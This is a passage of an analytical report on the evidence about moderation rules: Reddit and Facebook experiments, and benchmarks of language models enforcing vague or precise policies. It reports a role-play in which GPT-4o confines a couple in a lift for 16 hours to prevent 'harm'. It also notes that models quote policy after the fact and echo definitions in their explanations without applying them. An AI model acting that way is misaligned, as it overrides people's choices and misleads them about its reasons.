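In 2016 the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers, used software to pin a comment with the forum's rules to the top of randomly chosen discussions. The experiment ran for 29 days and covered 2,190 discussions, with 18,264 comments from newcomers (Matias, 2016, *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*). The moderators hid the pinned comments from themselves so they couldn't judge comments differently where the rules were displayed.

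Displaying the rules made newcomers' comments 8 percentage points more likely to comply. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70 per cent, although some had feared that strict rules would scare users away. In an early analysis of the same experiment, the increase was 38 per cent, so it is clearer that comments increased than by how much.

Moderators had removed about 52 per cent of newcomers' comments in the month before. If newcomers would have posted 100 comments without the display, about 48 would have followed the rules. With it, they would post 170, and about 95 would follow the rules. The forum would get nearly twice as many acceptable comments, but moderators would have to remove about 75 instead of 52.

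Matias could observe only people who commented, so the display may have attracted newcomers who were already more careful, without changing how anyone behaved. Anyone could also look up the rules in every discussion. The experiment therefore tested the effect of making rules more prominent, and can't show what happens when a platform keeps a rule secret or words it vaguely.

A rule may help more if people see it when they are about to break it. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a randomised experiment with 97,616 people posting in 33 Reddit communities over 63 days. Software checked each draft against rules that moderators had written, and intervened before the user submitted it. With this feature, more posts were still up after 72 hours, and moderators had fewer reports to review by hand. The feature did not affect how active the posters were afterwards. The sewing-machine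 seller never got a similar warning about verifying her new bank account. However, software can check a draft only against rules precise enough to program, so the result may not extend to rules such as "be civil".

*Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which general appeals to good behaviour did less. The experiment tested seven opening messages on an imitation social media feed with 4,081 participants. The messages appealed to such things as social norms, empathy or reputation, and none significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content. This is consistent with the Reddit results, because a reminder of what others approve of is not a rule that a moderator will enforce.

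### Laboratory evidence on uncertain rules

People seem to follow a clearly stated rule almost regardless of its content. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. According to a summary by UniDistance Suisse, compliance was high whether the rule required generosity or selfishness. The rule also made people less inclined to look for information that would serve their own interests. A platform therefore can't take obedience to its rules as evidence that the rules are good.

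Ambiguous rules substantially reduced compliance in experiments with 3,226 American online workers, who had money at stake. This was probably because people disapproved less of someone who bent an ambiguous rule. Compliance also fell when participants saw another person break a rule, but it did not rise when they saw someone obey it.

In another laboratory experiment, a legal limit varied unpredictably. Participants stayed further below the limit than was best for everyone when it varied a little, and went further above it than was best when it varied a lot. Critics of vague rules often say that such rules frighten honest people and that they restrain nobody. The experiment suggests that both can be true, depending on how vague the rule is. But participants in a laboratory lose a few dollars at most, and a trader whose livelihood depends on one account may stay cautious for much longer as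 a rule gets vaguer.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) defines self-censorship, or the chilling effect, as withholding or falsifying speech for fear of repercussions, and notes that very little large-scale research has measured it. One exception is a study of Turkish Twitter users after the attempted coup of 2016, when the government arrested thousands of people. Users deleted many old tweets and posted less on certain sensitive subjects. Fear of prison could have this effect whether the law is clear or vague. To isolate the effect of vagueness, a platform would have to give some users a precise rule and others a vague one, with the same penalty for both.

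### Correlational studies of explanations

Most of the research on notifying people of a decision is correlational. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. 18 per cent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 per cent didn't understand why it had happened. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to expect to post again.

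Reddit doesn't automatically tell users that moderators have removed a post, and most communities didn't tell them either. Communities that explained removals may have treated people better in other ways, which would also make removals seem fairer. Jhaver and colleagues didn't check whether the removals were correct, so some of the 37 per cent may have been puzzled because they had broken no rule.

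Another study Jhaver worked on, whose abstract appears in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to examine how moderators' explanations related to users' later posts and removals. Users who got explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. But moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often for people who seemed willing to listen.

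*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, compares bots with human moderators using 11.8 million removal explanations on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Each user received a compliance score from 0 to 1, which was high if the user neither cut back sharply on posting nor kept having posts removed. The average score was 0.045 higher after an explanation from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account, and 0.078 higher than after one from a moderator team's shared account. Users were also less likely to withdraw after a bot's explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally.

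Differences in the types of cases may explain part of the gap. About 55 per cent of the bots' explanations concerned problems with the user's account, compared with 15 per cent of those from personal accounts. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation, but bots may still have handled the clearest cases of each type. An account counted as a bot if its username contained "bot" or "auto", and many of these bots were probably simple filters. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to a language model that interprets a vague rule.

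The content of the explanations may matter more for legality. Messages that gave reasons were followed by fewer repeat removals when the user had broken a formatting rule, but by more when the problem was the account. Longer messages were followed by more repeat removals when the content was harmful or illegal. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasons help when the rule is clear and the user can correct the mistake. If so, a platform can't fully make up for a vague rule by explaining its decisions better. But every user in the comparison had received an explanation, so it can't show whether giving none would have been worse.

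### Deletions and warnings at Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) came closer to a randomised experiment on an AI enforcer. Cheng worked at Meta, and the study used data on 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments from the default view if they scored above one threshold, and deleted them and warned the commenters if they scored above a higher one.

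The researchers compared comments that scored just above a threshold with comments that scored just below it. If the threshold were 0.90, a comment scoring 0.901 would be almost the same as one scoring 0.899, so any difference in what the two commenters did next would probably result from Facebook's action. The method works only near the thresholds, so it can't show how people react when Facebook deletes an extreme threat or a plainly innocent remark.

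Among people with no recent violations, those just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next week. Deletion with a warning reduced this by 0.12, or about half. It also reduced their comments that week by 4.6, from about 13. After four weeks the effect on how much they posted was no longer clear, but they were still breaking fewer rules. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on posting or rule-breaking.

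The warning came with deletion and not with hiding, so its effect can't be separated from that of deletion itself, which also stops other people from replying. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, other participants broke fewer rules after a deletion too, although Facebook gave them no sign that anything had happened. The warning went only to the comment's author, so it can't have influenced the others directly. To measure what the warning added, Facebook would have to delete some comments with a warning and others without one.

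The study also counted a violation only when Facebook hid or deleted something, so a user who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

Harsher sanctions can have mixed effects. *Social Media Moderation and Content Generation* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that users of a major platform posted more answers after a temporary ban ended, but their quality fell. Users whom the platform had recognised with badges or recommendations reacted better and posted inappropriate material less often than before.

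### Appeals that didn't make decisions feel fairer

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment on contesting automated moderation decisions, which compared several appeal designs with no appeal. None of the designs made participants feel more in control or see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy.

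Participants' comments suggest a reason. They disputed the decision, but also questioned the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal form can do little about those last three complaints. *AppealMod* (2023), which describes a different appeal system, reports that participants used it to defend themselves, supply context and ask about the policies.

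The experiment measured how people felt, but the main purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes, so the lack of an effect on feelings doesn't show that there is no duty to offer one. If an appeals desk reverses 300 wrongful bans, those people get their accounts back, even if all of them still think the platform is unfair.

A null effect on behaviour would not refute the duty to give notice of the rule either. Fuller objected to judging people by rules they couldn't have known, and his objection would stand even if most users ignored every rule they could read. By contrast, the planning argument would be much weaker if nobody used published rules, but the Reddit experiments suggest that people do.

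Good effects on behaviour also don't settle whether people are owed notice of the rules. In the laboratory, a slightly unpredictable limit made people more cautious than a fixed one. A platform that cared only about reducing violations might therefore prefer not to tell users exactly where its limits are, and someone who defended notice only by its effect on behaviour would have no grounds to object.

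### What sanctioned users know

Sanctioned users often know little about the rules, even after a platform has told them that they broke one. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed people whom Twitter had told within the past 30 days that they had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm. Of these, 9.9 per cent said that Twitter had no rules about appropriate behaviour, and 15.7 per cent weren't sure whether it did. About a third said they had posted the tweet because they thought it was appropriate.

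The survey had 10,487 respondents, only 5.6 per cent of the people who saw the invitation. Understanding why Twitter wanted the tweet gone was strongly correlated with thinking the process fair (0.61, where 1 is perfect). Thinking it fair was only weakly related to breaking fewer rules over the next 90 days. The full statistical model, which included past violations, explained 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. These are only correlations, but they suggest that explaining a sanction affects how fair people think it is much more than how they behave afterwards.

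Two recent European surveys asked whether people were notified of decisions against them. One, *Are you aware of your rights online?* by Finland's communications regulator, Traficom, covers 3,000 adults in Finland surveyed in late 2025. Twelve per cent said that in the past year a platform had removed or restricted their content without justification, or had deleted their account. Of these roughly 360 people, 44 per cent had received reasons, 38 per cent a notice without reasons, and 16 per cent no notice at all. The margin of error on these shares is about five percentage points. The survey left out people who thought their removal was justified, and they may have received better explanations.

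*We Have European Rules, but No Protection* reports a survey of 1,524 Czechs by CEDMO, a research network that monitors digital media, in January and February 2026. Eight per cent had had content removed in the past year, and half of those had appealed. Only 14 per cent of the appeals succeeded, but that is about nine people, too few to compare with the 30 per cent of appealed decisions that platforms reversed across the EU. In 45 per cent of cases, the users didn't know who had removed their content. Users who can't tell whether Facebook or a group's volunteer administrator removed a post don't know whose rules to read.

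## Tests of how AI models apply vague and precise rules

Publishing a rule helps people only if the AI enforcer interprets it roughly as they do. When two models reach opposite verdicts on the same post under the same rule, even a careful user can't predict whether she will be sanctioned. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models disagree about a rule and whether better wording reduces the disagreement.

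### Fifty-six rules and five judges

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a role-play in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. One law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When the researchers mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown outside, GPT-4 shut the doors on a couple who wanted to leave, and it was still holding them 16 hours later in the role-play. It had chosen one reading of "harm" over another that would have given imprisonment more weight.

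To find out how common such choices are, He and colleagues took 56 rules from a constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its model Claude. A constitution here is a list of principles that a developer uses in training. The original principles were instructions to pick the better of two answers, such as the one that most encourages freedom and equality. The researchers rewrote each one as a command, for example "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity".

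Five freely downloadable models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then acted as judges. They read conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT, and answered yes or no when asked whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule. The judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations. To save money, the researchers used their full set of 5,000 conversations only for the five rules on which the judges had disagreed most.

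For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges split most often, in 94 per cent of conversations, on a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They split in only 21 per cent on a rule about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion.

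Models make mistakes, so they would sometimes split even under a perfectly clear rule. If each of five judges erred at random in 5 per cent of cases, all five would be right in about 77 per cent (0.95⁵), and at least one would dissent in the other 23 per cent. Mistakes at that rate could account for the whole 21 per cent on the freedom rule, but would fall far short of 94 per cent.

Suppose a user asks for a banana bread recipe and gets a good one. One judge could say the recipe breaks the equality rule because it never mentions equality, and another could say it complies because nothing in it denies equality. He et al. point out that training with a constitution includes no explicit check on whether a rule applies to the case, and this probably explains much of the disagreement. Turning the principles into commands may have increased it because, unlike a principle for choosing between two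 answers, a command has to specify how much equality is enough.

If a split among five models is a fair sign of unclear wording, at least 20 of these rules would be too vague for a criminal statute under the European Court's test. This is a warning to any platform that wants to enforce principles written in the same style against its users. It is not a criticism of the constitution, because Anthropic never meant these rules to be used for punishment.

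### Measuring disagreement

Counting split decisions treats a 4–1 vote like a 3–2 vote. He and colleagues therefore also calculate the Shannon entropy of the verdicts, which measures how evenly they divide. If a share *p* of the interpreters say that a reply complies, and the rest say that it doesn't, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

With 12 interpreters:

all agree: H = 0

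11–1 split: H = −(11/12) log₂ (11/12) − (1/12) log₂ (1/12) ≈ 0.12 + 0.30 ≈ 0.41

6–6 split: H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

The researchers average this figure over all the conversations, so it doesn't show how the disagreement is spread. An average of 0.41 could mean that every conversation had a single dissenter, or that the interpreters split evenly on 41 per cent of conversations and agreed on the rest. The second case would be much worse for the people judged, since four in ten would get a verdict no better than a coin toss.

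The 12 interpreters in this part of the study were all the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, given 12 different instructions on how to read a rule. He and colleagues adapted the instructions from a handbook on legal texts by the American judge Antonin Scalia and the writer Bryan Garner. One instruction tells the model to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, another to pursue the rule's purpose, and a third to treat anything the rule doesn't mention as outside it.

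The test of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with 12 different instructions and the test of five models gave almost opposite results on which rules are vague. The equality rule divided the five models most, with an average entropy of 0.81. With five models, one dissenter gives an entropy of 0.72 and two give 0.97. Yet Qwen2.5-32B gave nearly the same verdicts on that rule however the researchers told it to read the rule, with an entropy of at most 0.03. A rule on opposing torture and slavery divided the five models relatively little, but it was among the five rules on which the 12 instructions produced the most disagreement.

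A platform that tested its policy only on its own model could see near-perfect consistency and conclude that the policy was clear, when the model had merely settled on one of several legitimate meanings, as in ambiguity collapse. Testing the policy on models from several developers would be a better check, and testing it on users would be better still.

He and colleagues also tested cases where the literal and purposive readings of a rule led to opposite verdicts. Without any instruction, all five models usually favoured the purposive reading, though how often varied by rule. In an AI enforcer that bans people, this tendency could lead to punishment by analogy. Reading for purpose can also help the accused, for instance when a joke violates the wording of a rule against threats. A platform could tell its model to read for purpose only when that favours the user.

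Giving all five models the same reading instruction usually made them agree more. On the equality rule, the best instruction cut the entropy from 0.81 to 0.55. But no single instruction worked for every rule. For a rule requiring replies to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", 11 of the 12 instructions created at least as much disagreement as they removed.

### Rewording a rule until the readings agree

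The alternative is to change the rule. He and colleagues chose the five rules on which the 12 readings differed most and had a smaller model rewrite them in two ways. In the first, the smaller model repeatedly proposed ten versions, and the researchers kept the one that produced the most agreement each time. In the second, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the readings and for staying close to the original text. They then tested the new versions on the 5,000 conversations, which they had not used in the rewriting.

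| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Best revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, reputation and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect the right to" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
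| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For the rule on threats to humanity, changing a few words had an effect like going from one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in 8 of every 100 conversations. Better models or more computing power might not have achieved this.

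Three of the five revisions turned a duty into a prohibition. A factual reply about slavery in ancient Rome that never condemns slavery might break a rule to "discourage and oppose" it, but it plainly complies with a rule not to "promote or condone" it. The prohibition is easier to apply but demands less. That is usually a good tradeoff for a rule that carries sanctions, because people can much more easily tell what to avoid than how much support for a cause will satisfy an enforcer. The drawback is that a prohibition does not require the chatbot to speak out against cruelty, which some people may want it to do.

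Seven people checked whether the revisions had substantially changed the original meaning. A majority thought the versions in the table had not, but most revisions produced by repeated rewriting failed this check. One turned the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply meets that demand, but it has little to do with the survival of humanity.

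Low entropy also doesn't mean that the verdicts are right. Twelve interpreters would score zero if they all passed every reply or all failed every reply. A clear but arbitrary rule, such as one that banned every seller whose name begins with K, would also score zero. Consistency is still useful because people can plan around even a bad rule if it is applied consistently, but someone has to judge separately whether the rule is good.

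He and colleagues measured the improvement with Qwen2.5-32B, the same model they had used to choose the revisions, so the new wording may work better for that model than for other models or for people. Qwen2.5-32B and the other four judges are also old now. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't determine how much equality a banana bread recipe must recognise if the people who wrote the rule never decided.

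### Detailed rules on Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues introduced a more recent test, ModerationBench, in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026). It used a real platform's policy and 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky. A quarter of the posts were chosen at random, and Bluesky's moderation service had labelled another quarter as, for instance, pornographic, rude or threatening. A third quarter closely resembled labelled posts but had no label, and the rest came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

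Two of the researchers independently decided whether each post deserved a label, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a pilot round, the researchers had written a codebook for hard cases such as artistic nudity and violent figures of speech. The models weren't given the codebook, so they were tested against verdicts that rested partly on criteria they didn't have. Ordinary users are in roughly the same position.

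The researchers gave each model Bluesky's policy at four levels of detail. The shortest version, at 242 words, named and briefly defined the labels. The other three versions added 1,574 words of community guidelines, which explain the purposes of moderation, 1,198 words of detailed rules about what each label covers, or both. The full version had about 3,000 words, which is short by industry standards, since Meta's policy has more than 26,000.

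Bluesky is unusually open about part of its operating criteria. It buys image scores from the company Hive and publishes the code that turns those scores into labels, so anyone can look up that a self-harm score of 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. But Bluesky hasn't published the rules its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Majumdar and colleagues therefore had a language model write detailed rules from Hive's documentation. For the labels that humans apply, they borrowed phrases from one of Bluesky's transparency reports. Their results show how models respond to detailed rules in general, but not how faithfully a model would apply the rules Bluesky's staff use.

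With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging. They also raised the F1 score by up to 25 per cent. F1 combines two measures of accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of posts deserving a flag that a model flags. Precision here again means statistical precision, the share of flags that are correct, rather than the precision of a rule. In this test, though, more precise rules did lead to higher statistical precision.

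Spelling out the rules helped the models more than explaining the purposes of moderation, although defenders of vague standards argue that people who understand a purpose can apply it sensibly to new cases. Detailed rules tended to make different models agree more, while explaining the purposes could make them agree slightly less on borderline posts.

### Sixteen caught, thirteen wrongly flagged

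F1 scores are easier to picture as numbers of posts. Majumdar and colleagues give two figures for the share of random posts that deserved a label, 2.7 per cent and 2.4 per cent. Their recall figures fit the lower share, or 24 posts in 1,000. With the full policy, the models and Bluesky's own system would then have done as follows.

| System | Rightly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
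| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 8 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 8 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 9 | 19 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 10 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 21 | 0 | 0.22 |

If 27 posts deserved a label, Gemini would have caught 18 and wrongly flagged about 15, which makes little difference. Few posts deserved a label either way, so a single post changes recall by about four percentage points, and the gap between Gemma and Qwen isn't meaningful.

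Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models "substantially outperform" Bluesky's system, because Gemini's F1 score is nearly three times as high. Users who want to see fewer disturbing pictures would agree, but those who post harmless ones would prefer Bluesky's system, which wrongly flagged nobody in this sample. F1 also doesn't measure what happens to a flagged post. Wrongly flagging 13 posts in 1,000 is a nuisance if they are only labeled, but would be intolerable if their posters were banned. Bluesky usually applies a label, and it allows consensual adult content that carries one, so some of the 24 posts may have broken no rule.

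The researchers counted 1.14 billion posts on Bluesky between March and December 2025. If Gemini's rate of wrong flags held for all of them, it would have wrongly flagged about 15 million. The invented bank's fraud filter has the same problem of scale. A more precise rule reduces the number of wrong flags but doesn't eliminate them.

Bluesky's cautious system could apply the same public rule to similar pictures from two users and label only one. The researchers thought that 35 per cent of the unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones deserved a label, and that 16 per cent of the labelled posts did not. Vague rules can cause this kind of uneven treatment, but here much of it probably comes from weak detection.

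### Half of the policy goes uncited

After each verdict on a post that Bluesky had labelled, Majumdar and colleagues asked the model to quote the parts of the policy that supported the verdict. The full policy contained 177 rules. Gemma 4 never quoted 50 per cent of them and Qwen 3.5 never quoted 48 per cent. The shares for Gemini and GPT-5.6 were similar.

This doesn't prove that half of the policy was useless, because many of Bluesky's guidelines concern scams, copyright or evading a ban, and the sample contained few such cases. The quotations are also weak evidence of what determined a verdict, because the models supplied them after reaching it and may have chosen them to justify it.

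Two models disagreed about a post that said punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma labelled it a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence against groups. Qwen labelled it safe and quoted the rule that allows harsh or provocative political commentary. Both rules are in the policy, and both are relevant to the post. A longer policy can give a model more support for whichever verdict it reaches, unless the policy also explains which rule prevails when two apply.

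Two of the researchers reviewed the posts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed and chose the better decision for each. They often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, they chose the same decision only 40 per cent of the time. These were the hardest posts, and on most others both the people and the models agreed. But nobody can measure a model's accuracy on a rule against rudeness when the people marking the answers can't agree on what is rude. A platform that suspended users over such posts would be punishing them under a rule whose meaning it had not settled.

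### Examples in place of rules

Majumdar and colleagues also had the models work from examples, much as lawyers in common-law countries learn much of the law from decided cases. Instead of detailed rules, they gave the models the short definitions, ten earlier posts for each label and ten safe posts. When the examples were typical of their labels, Gemini did about as well as it had with the full policy. Gemma caught 22 of the 24 random posts that deserved flagging, up from 16, but the number it wrongly flagged rose from 22 to about 49.

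The researchers also tried using the labelled posts that most resembled the one under review as examples. The results were much worse, although a lawyer would expect the closest precedents to be the most helpful. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts that the models flagged rose from 14 per cent with typical examples to 29 per cent with the closest matches. Mistaken findings of rudeness more than doubled. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the models were matching superficial words and images.

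This looks a lot like punishment by analogy. The models received a harmless post alongside the offending posts it most resembled, and they often classified it as offensive too. A lawyer who compares a case with a precedent also looks for differences, and a detailed rule specifies which differences matter. Using typical examples instead of the full written policy also raised the cost of judging the 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6 from $63 to about $2,000, largely because each request included so many pictures.

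### Two wordings of the same policy

Platforms that use language models often paste their policy into the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Spotify researchers Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording of such a prompt matters. They used 2,115 requests that people had typed to create music playlists. Moderators had sorted these requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini sort the same requests under several versions of one policy, which differed in style and layout but were supposed to mean the same thing.

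Accuracy was highest with a version of the policy that used headings and bullet points, and lowest with a wordy version. In a separate test, the researchers gradually added facts and examples to the policy, and accuracy rose on average, though not for every category. Adding information to a policy therefore seems to improve accuracy, but adding words without information seems to reduce it. A company that responded to complaints about vagueness by just making its sentences longer would make its policy work worse for its model, and probably for its users.

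Two versions were almost equally accurate. The one with altered punctuation had an accuracy of 0.7890, and the more concise one had an accuracy of 0.7897. Each got about 21% of requests wrong, but not all the same ones, which computer scientists call predictive multiplicity. An engineer comparing the averages has no reason to prefer either version, but the choice determines whether the platform treats some users' requests as hateful.

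Users can't see the prompt and would have no reason to suspect that a comma affected the verdict. Palla and colleagues recommend logging each change to a prompt and the reason for it, which would also help to trace drift over time. They admit that it is hard to decide which changes to log, because recording every comma is a burden even though a single one can change a verdict.

The finding also strengthens the case for the safeguard that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the policy. This would cost a few more pence per case and could protect people whose verdicts depend on how the policy is punctuated, but it would not help anyone the model misjudges under every paraphrase.

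GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when Palla and colleagues tested it, and current models may be less sensitive to layout. The researchers also used the same model throughout, so they couldn't tell how much of the problem a better one would solve. They worry that platforms will start to favor rules that models handle well over rules that suit their communities. The song about safety is an absurd example of what can happen when ease of enforcement is the main goal.

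### Rules that depend on who is speaking

Some rules are clear to the people who must follow them but hard for a model to apply. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for their own group to show affection or pride, which linguists call reclaiming it. If a platform announced that it allows reclaimed slurs and forbids hostile ones, a Black user who greets a friend with the n-word would know that the rule allows it.

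In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit published in November, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether models can distinguish reclaimed slurs from disparaging ones. They used 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it to disparage. Chance and Chang compared the majority view with the verdicts of four general models, including GPT-4o, and four models built for moderation.

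The systems agreed with the communities only slightly more than chance would produce, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every score was below zero, which means the systems agreed with the community less than chance would produce. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaiming the slur, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were right more often than that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt.

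Definitions improved the results for four of the six systems that could use them and worsened them for the other two. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved most when Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. But it gave lower scores to hostile posts as well as reclaimed ones, so part of the gain came from treating every post more leniently. Definitions changed the models' explanations more reliably than their decisions. With definitions in the prompt, the models filled their explanations with words such as "camaraderie" and "pride". A user who received one of these explanations might think the platform had applied its definition to her case, when the model had mostly repeated it.

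The comparison has a flaw that probably makes the definitions look more useful than they were. Chance and Chang took their benchmark from a question that told community members to suppose the author belonged to the group. The longer prompt with definitions told the models to assume this too, but the basic prompt didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this instruction rather than the definitions. The test also used only 300 posts, and the general models are at least a generation old.

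Two of the moderation models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, couldn't use the definitions because their developers had built the rules in during training. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. It was designed to screen requests to chatbots, so this result isn't a fair measure of its makers' work, but it is a reason for platforms to be cautious about reusing the model. Llama Guard 3 follows a public standard that defines hateful content as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. The model often flagged friendly greetings, which do neither. The criteria it applied were in effect harsher than the published rule, as they were under the secret British detention policy, although in this case nobody had decided to make them harsher.

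ModerationBench also tested Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the same model, which does accept a different policy in its prompt. Under its own rules, it flagged 15 per cent of the posts from news outlets, universities and other organisations, though the researchers thought none of those posts deserved a label. Given Bluesky's policy, it still flagged 4 per cent, and on random posts it remained much less accurate than the general model it was built from. If a platform publishes a careful rule but applies it with a model trained on another organisation's rules, it may end up enforcing a mixture of the two.

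A more precise definition can't supply a fact that is missing from the post. If the rule depends on who the speaker is, the enforcer has to find that out, most obviously by asking her. None of these four studies let the person being judged respond, and none attached a real sanction to a verdict. The models saw one conversation, request or post at a time, without the surrounding thread or the user's earlier conduct. An AI enforcer that bans people would usually have more information than that, and would need it, because a ban typically depends on how often someone broke the rules and sometimes on whether she meant to.

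## Sanctions after a change of rule or model

Companies often rewrite their policies and replace the models that apply them, so an act can be allowed one month and sanctioned the next. In an invented case, a chef sells a kitchen knife with a 15-centimetre blade on an online marketplace in March, and the marketplace bans him for it in September. In June, the marketplace had changed either its rule or its model. It may have rewritten its published rule from "no weapons" to "no knives". Or the rule may have said "no dangerous goods" all along, and the new model counts kitchen knives as dangerous although the old one didn't. Or the rule may always have said "no blades longer than 10 centimetres", and only the new model can judge length from a photograph. The chef might get the same email in each case, but his complaint is much stronger in some cases than in others.

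### A rewritten rule

Banning the chef for a March listing under a rule written in June plainly violates non-retroactivity. Even if he had read everything the marketplace had published by March, he could not have foreseen the ban. If his listing is still up in June, the marketplace can remove it, because removal only stops a sale that the new rule forbids. If it wants to penalise sellers for leaving old listings up, it should first give them time to delete those listings.

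Under the EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, a platform that changes its terms must notify sellers and then wait for a period that is "reasonable and proportionate" to the change and lasts at least 15 days, according to the text on EU Monitor. legalblog.ie's *Online Intermediation* adds that a change made without this notice is void, with exceptions for legal obligations and sudden cybersecurity risks. Article 8 also restricts retroactive changes.

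Sellers need both advance notice and a restriction on retroactive terms. Suppose a marketplace announces on March 1 that from March 16 it will ban anyone who has sold a knife in the past year. It has given 15 days' notice, but a seller can't use those days to undo a sale from the previous autumn, so only the restriction on retroactive terms helps her.

That restriction may soon disappear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) is still in force, but the Commission has proposed repealing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a larger package summarised in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission would have kept a few articles until the end of 2032, including due process protections such as the duties to give reasons for a suspension and to handle complaints. It would not have kept the articles on notice of new terms and on retroactive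 terms.

National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, preferred to amend the regulation. Two Council drafts, one discussed in May (Council of the EU, 2026) and one from June (Council of the EU, 2026), keep the 15 days' notice but delete Article 8. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note to the negotiators, says the compromise avoids overlap with other laws. It is hard to see which law Article 8 overlaps with. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about significant changes, but it doesn't expressly forbid retroactive ones.

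Full repeal would also cause a technical problem, because the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, relies on the regulation's definitions (Göhsl, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they still had to negotiate with the Parliament. By early December the Parliament had paused its own talks because its largest group was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

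A platform can also change the penalty for an offence without changing the offence itself. Suppose a user has six strikes and the platform lowers the number that closes an account from ten to five. If it closes his account immediately, it punishes his old posts more heavily than its rules allowed when he wrote them. If it announces the new threshold and waits until he breaks a rule again, he has had a chance to avoid the heavier penalty. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the second approach in *Achour v. France* (2006). A man with an old drug conviction received a heavier sentence for a new offence under a repeat-offender law that France had passed after his conviction but before the new offence.

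### Five weeks' notice of a rule against cruelty

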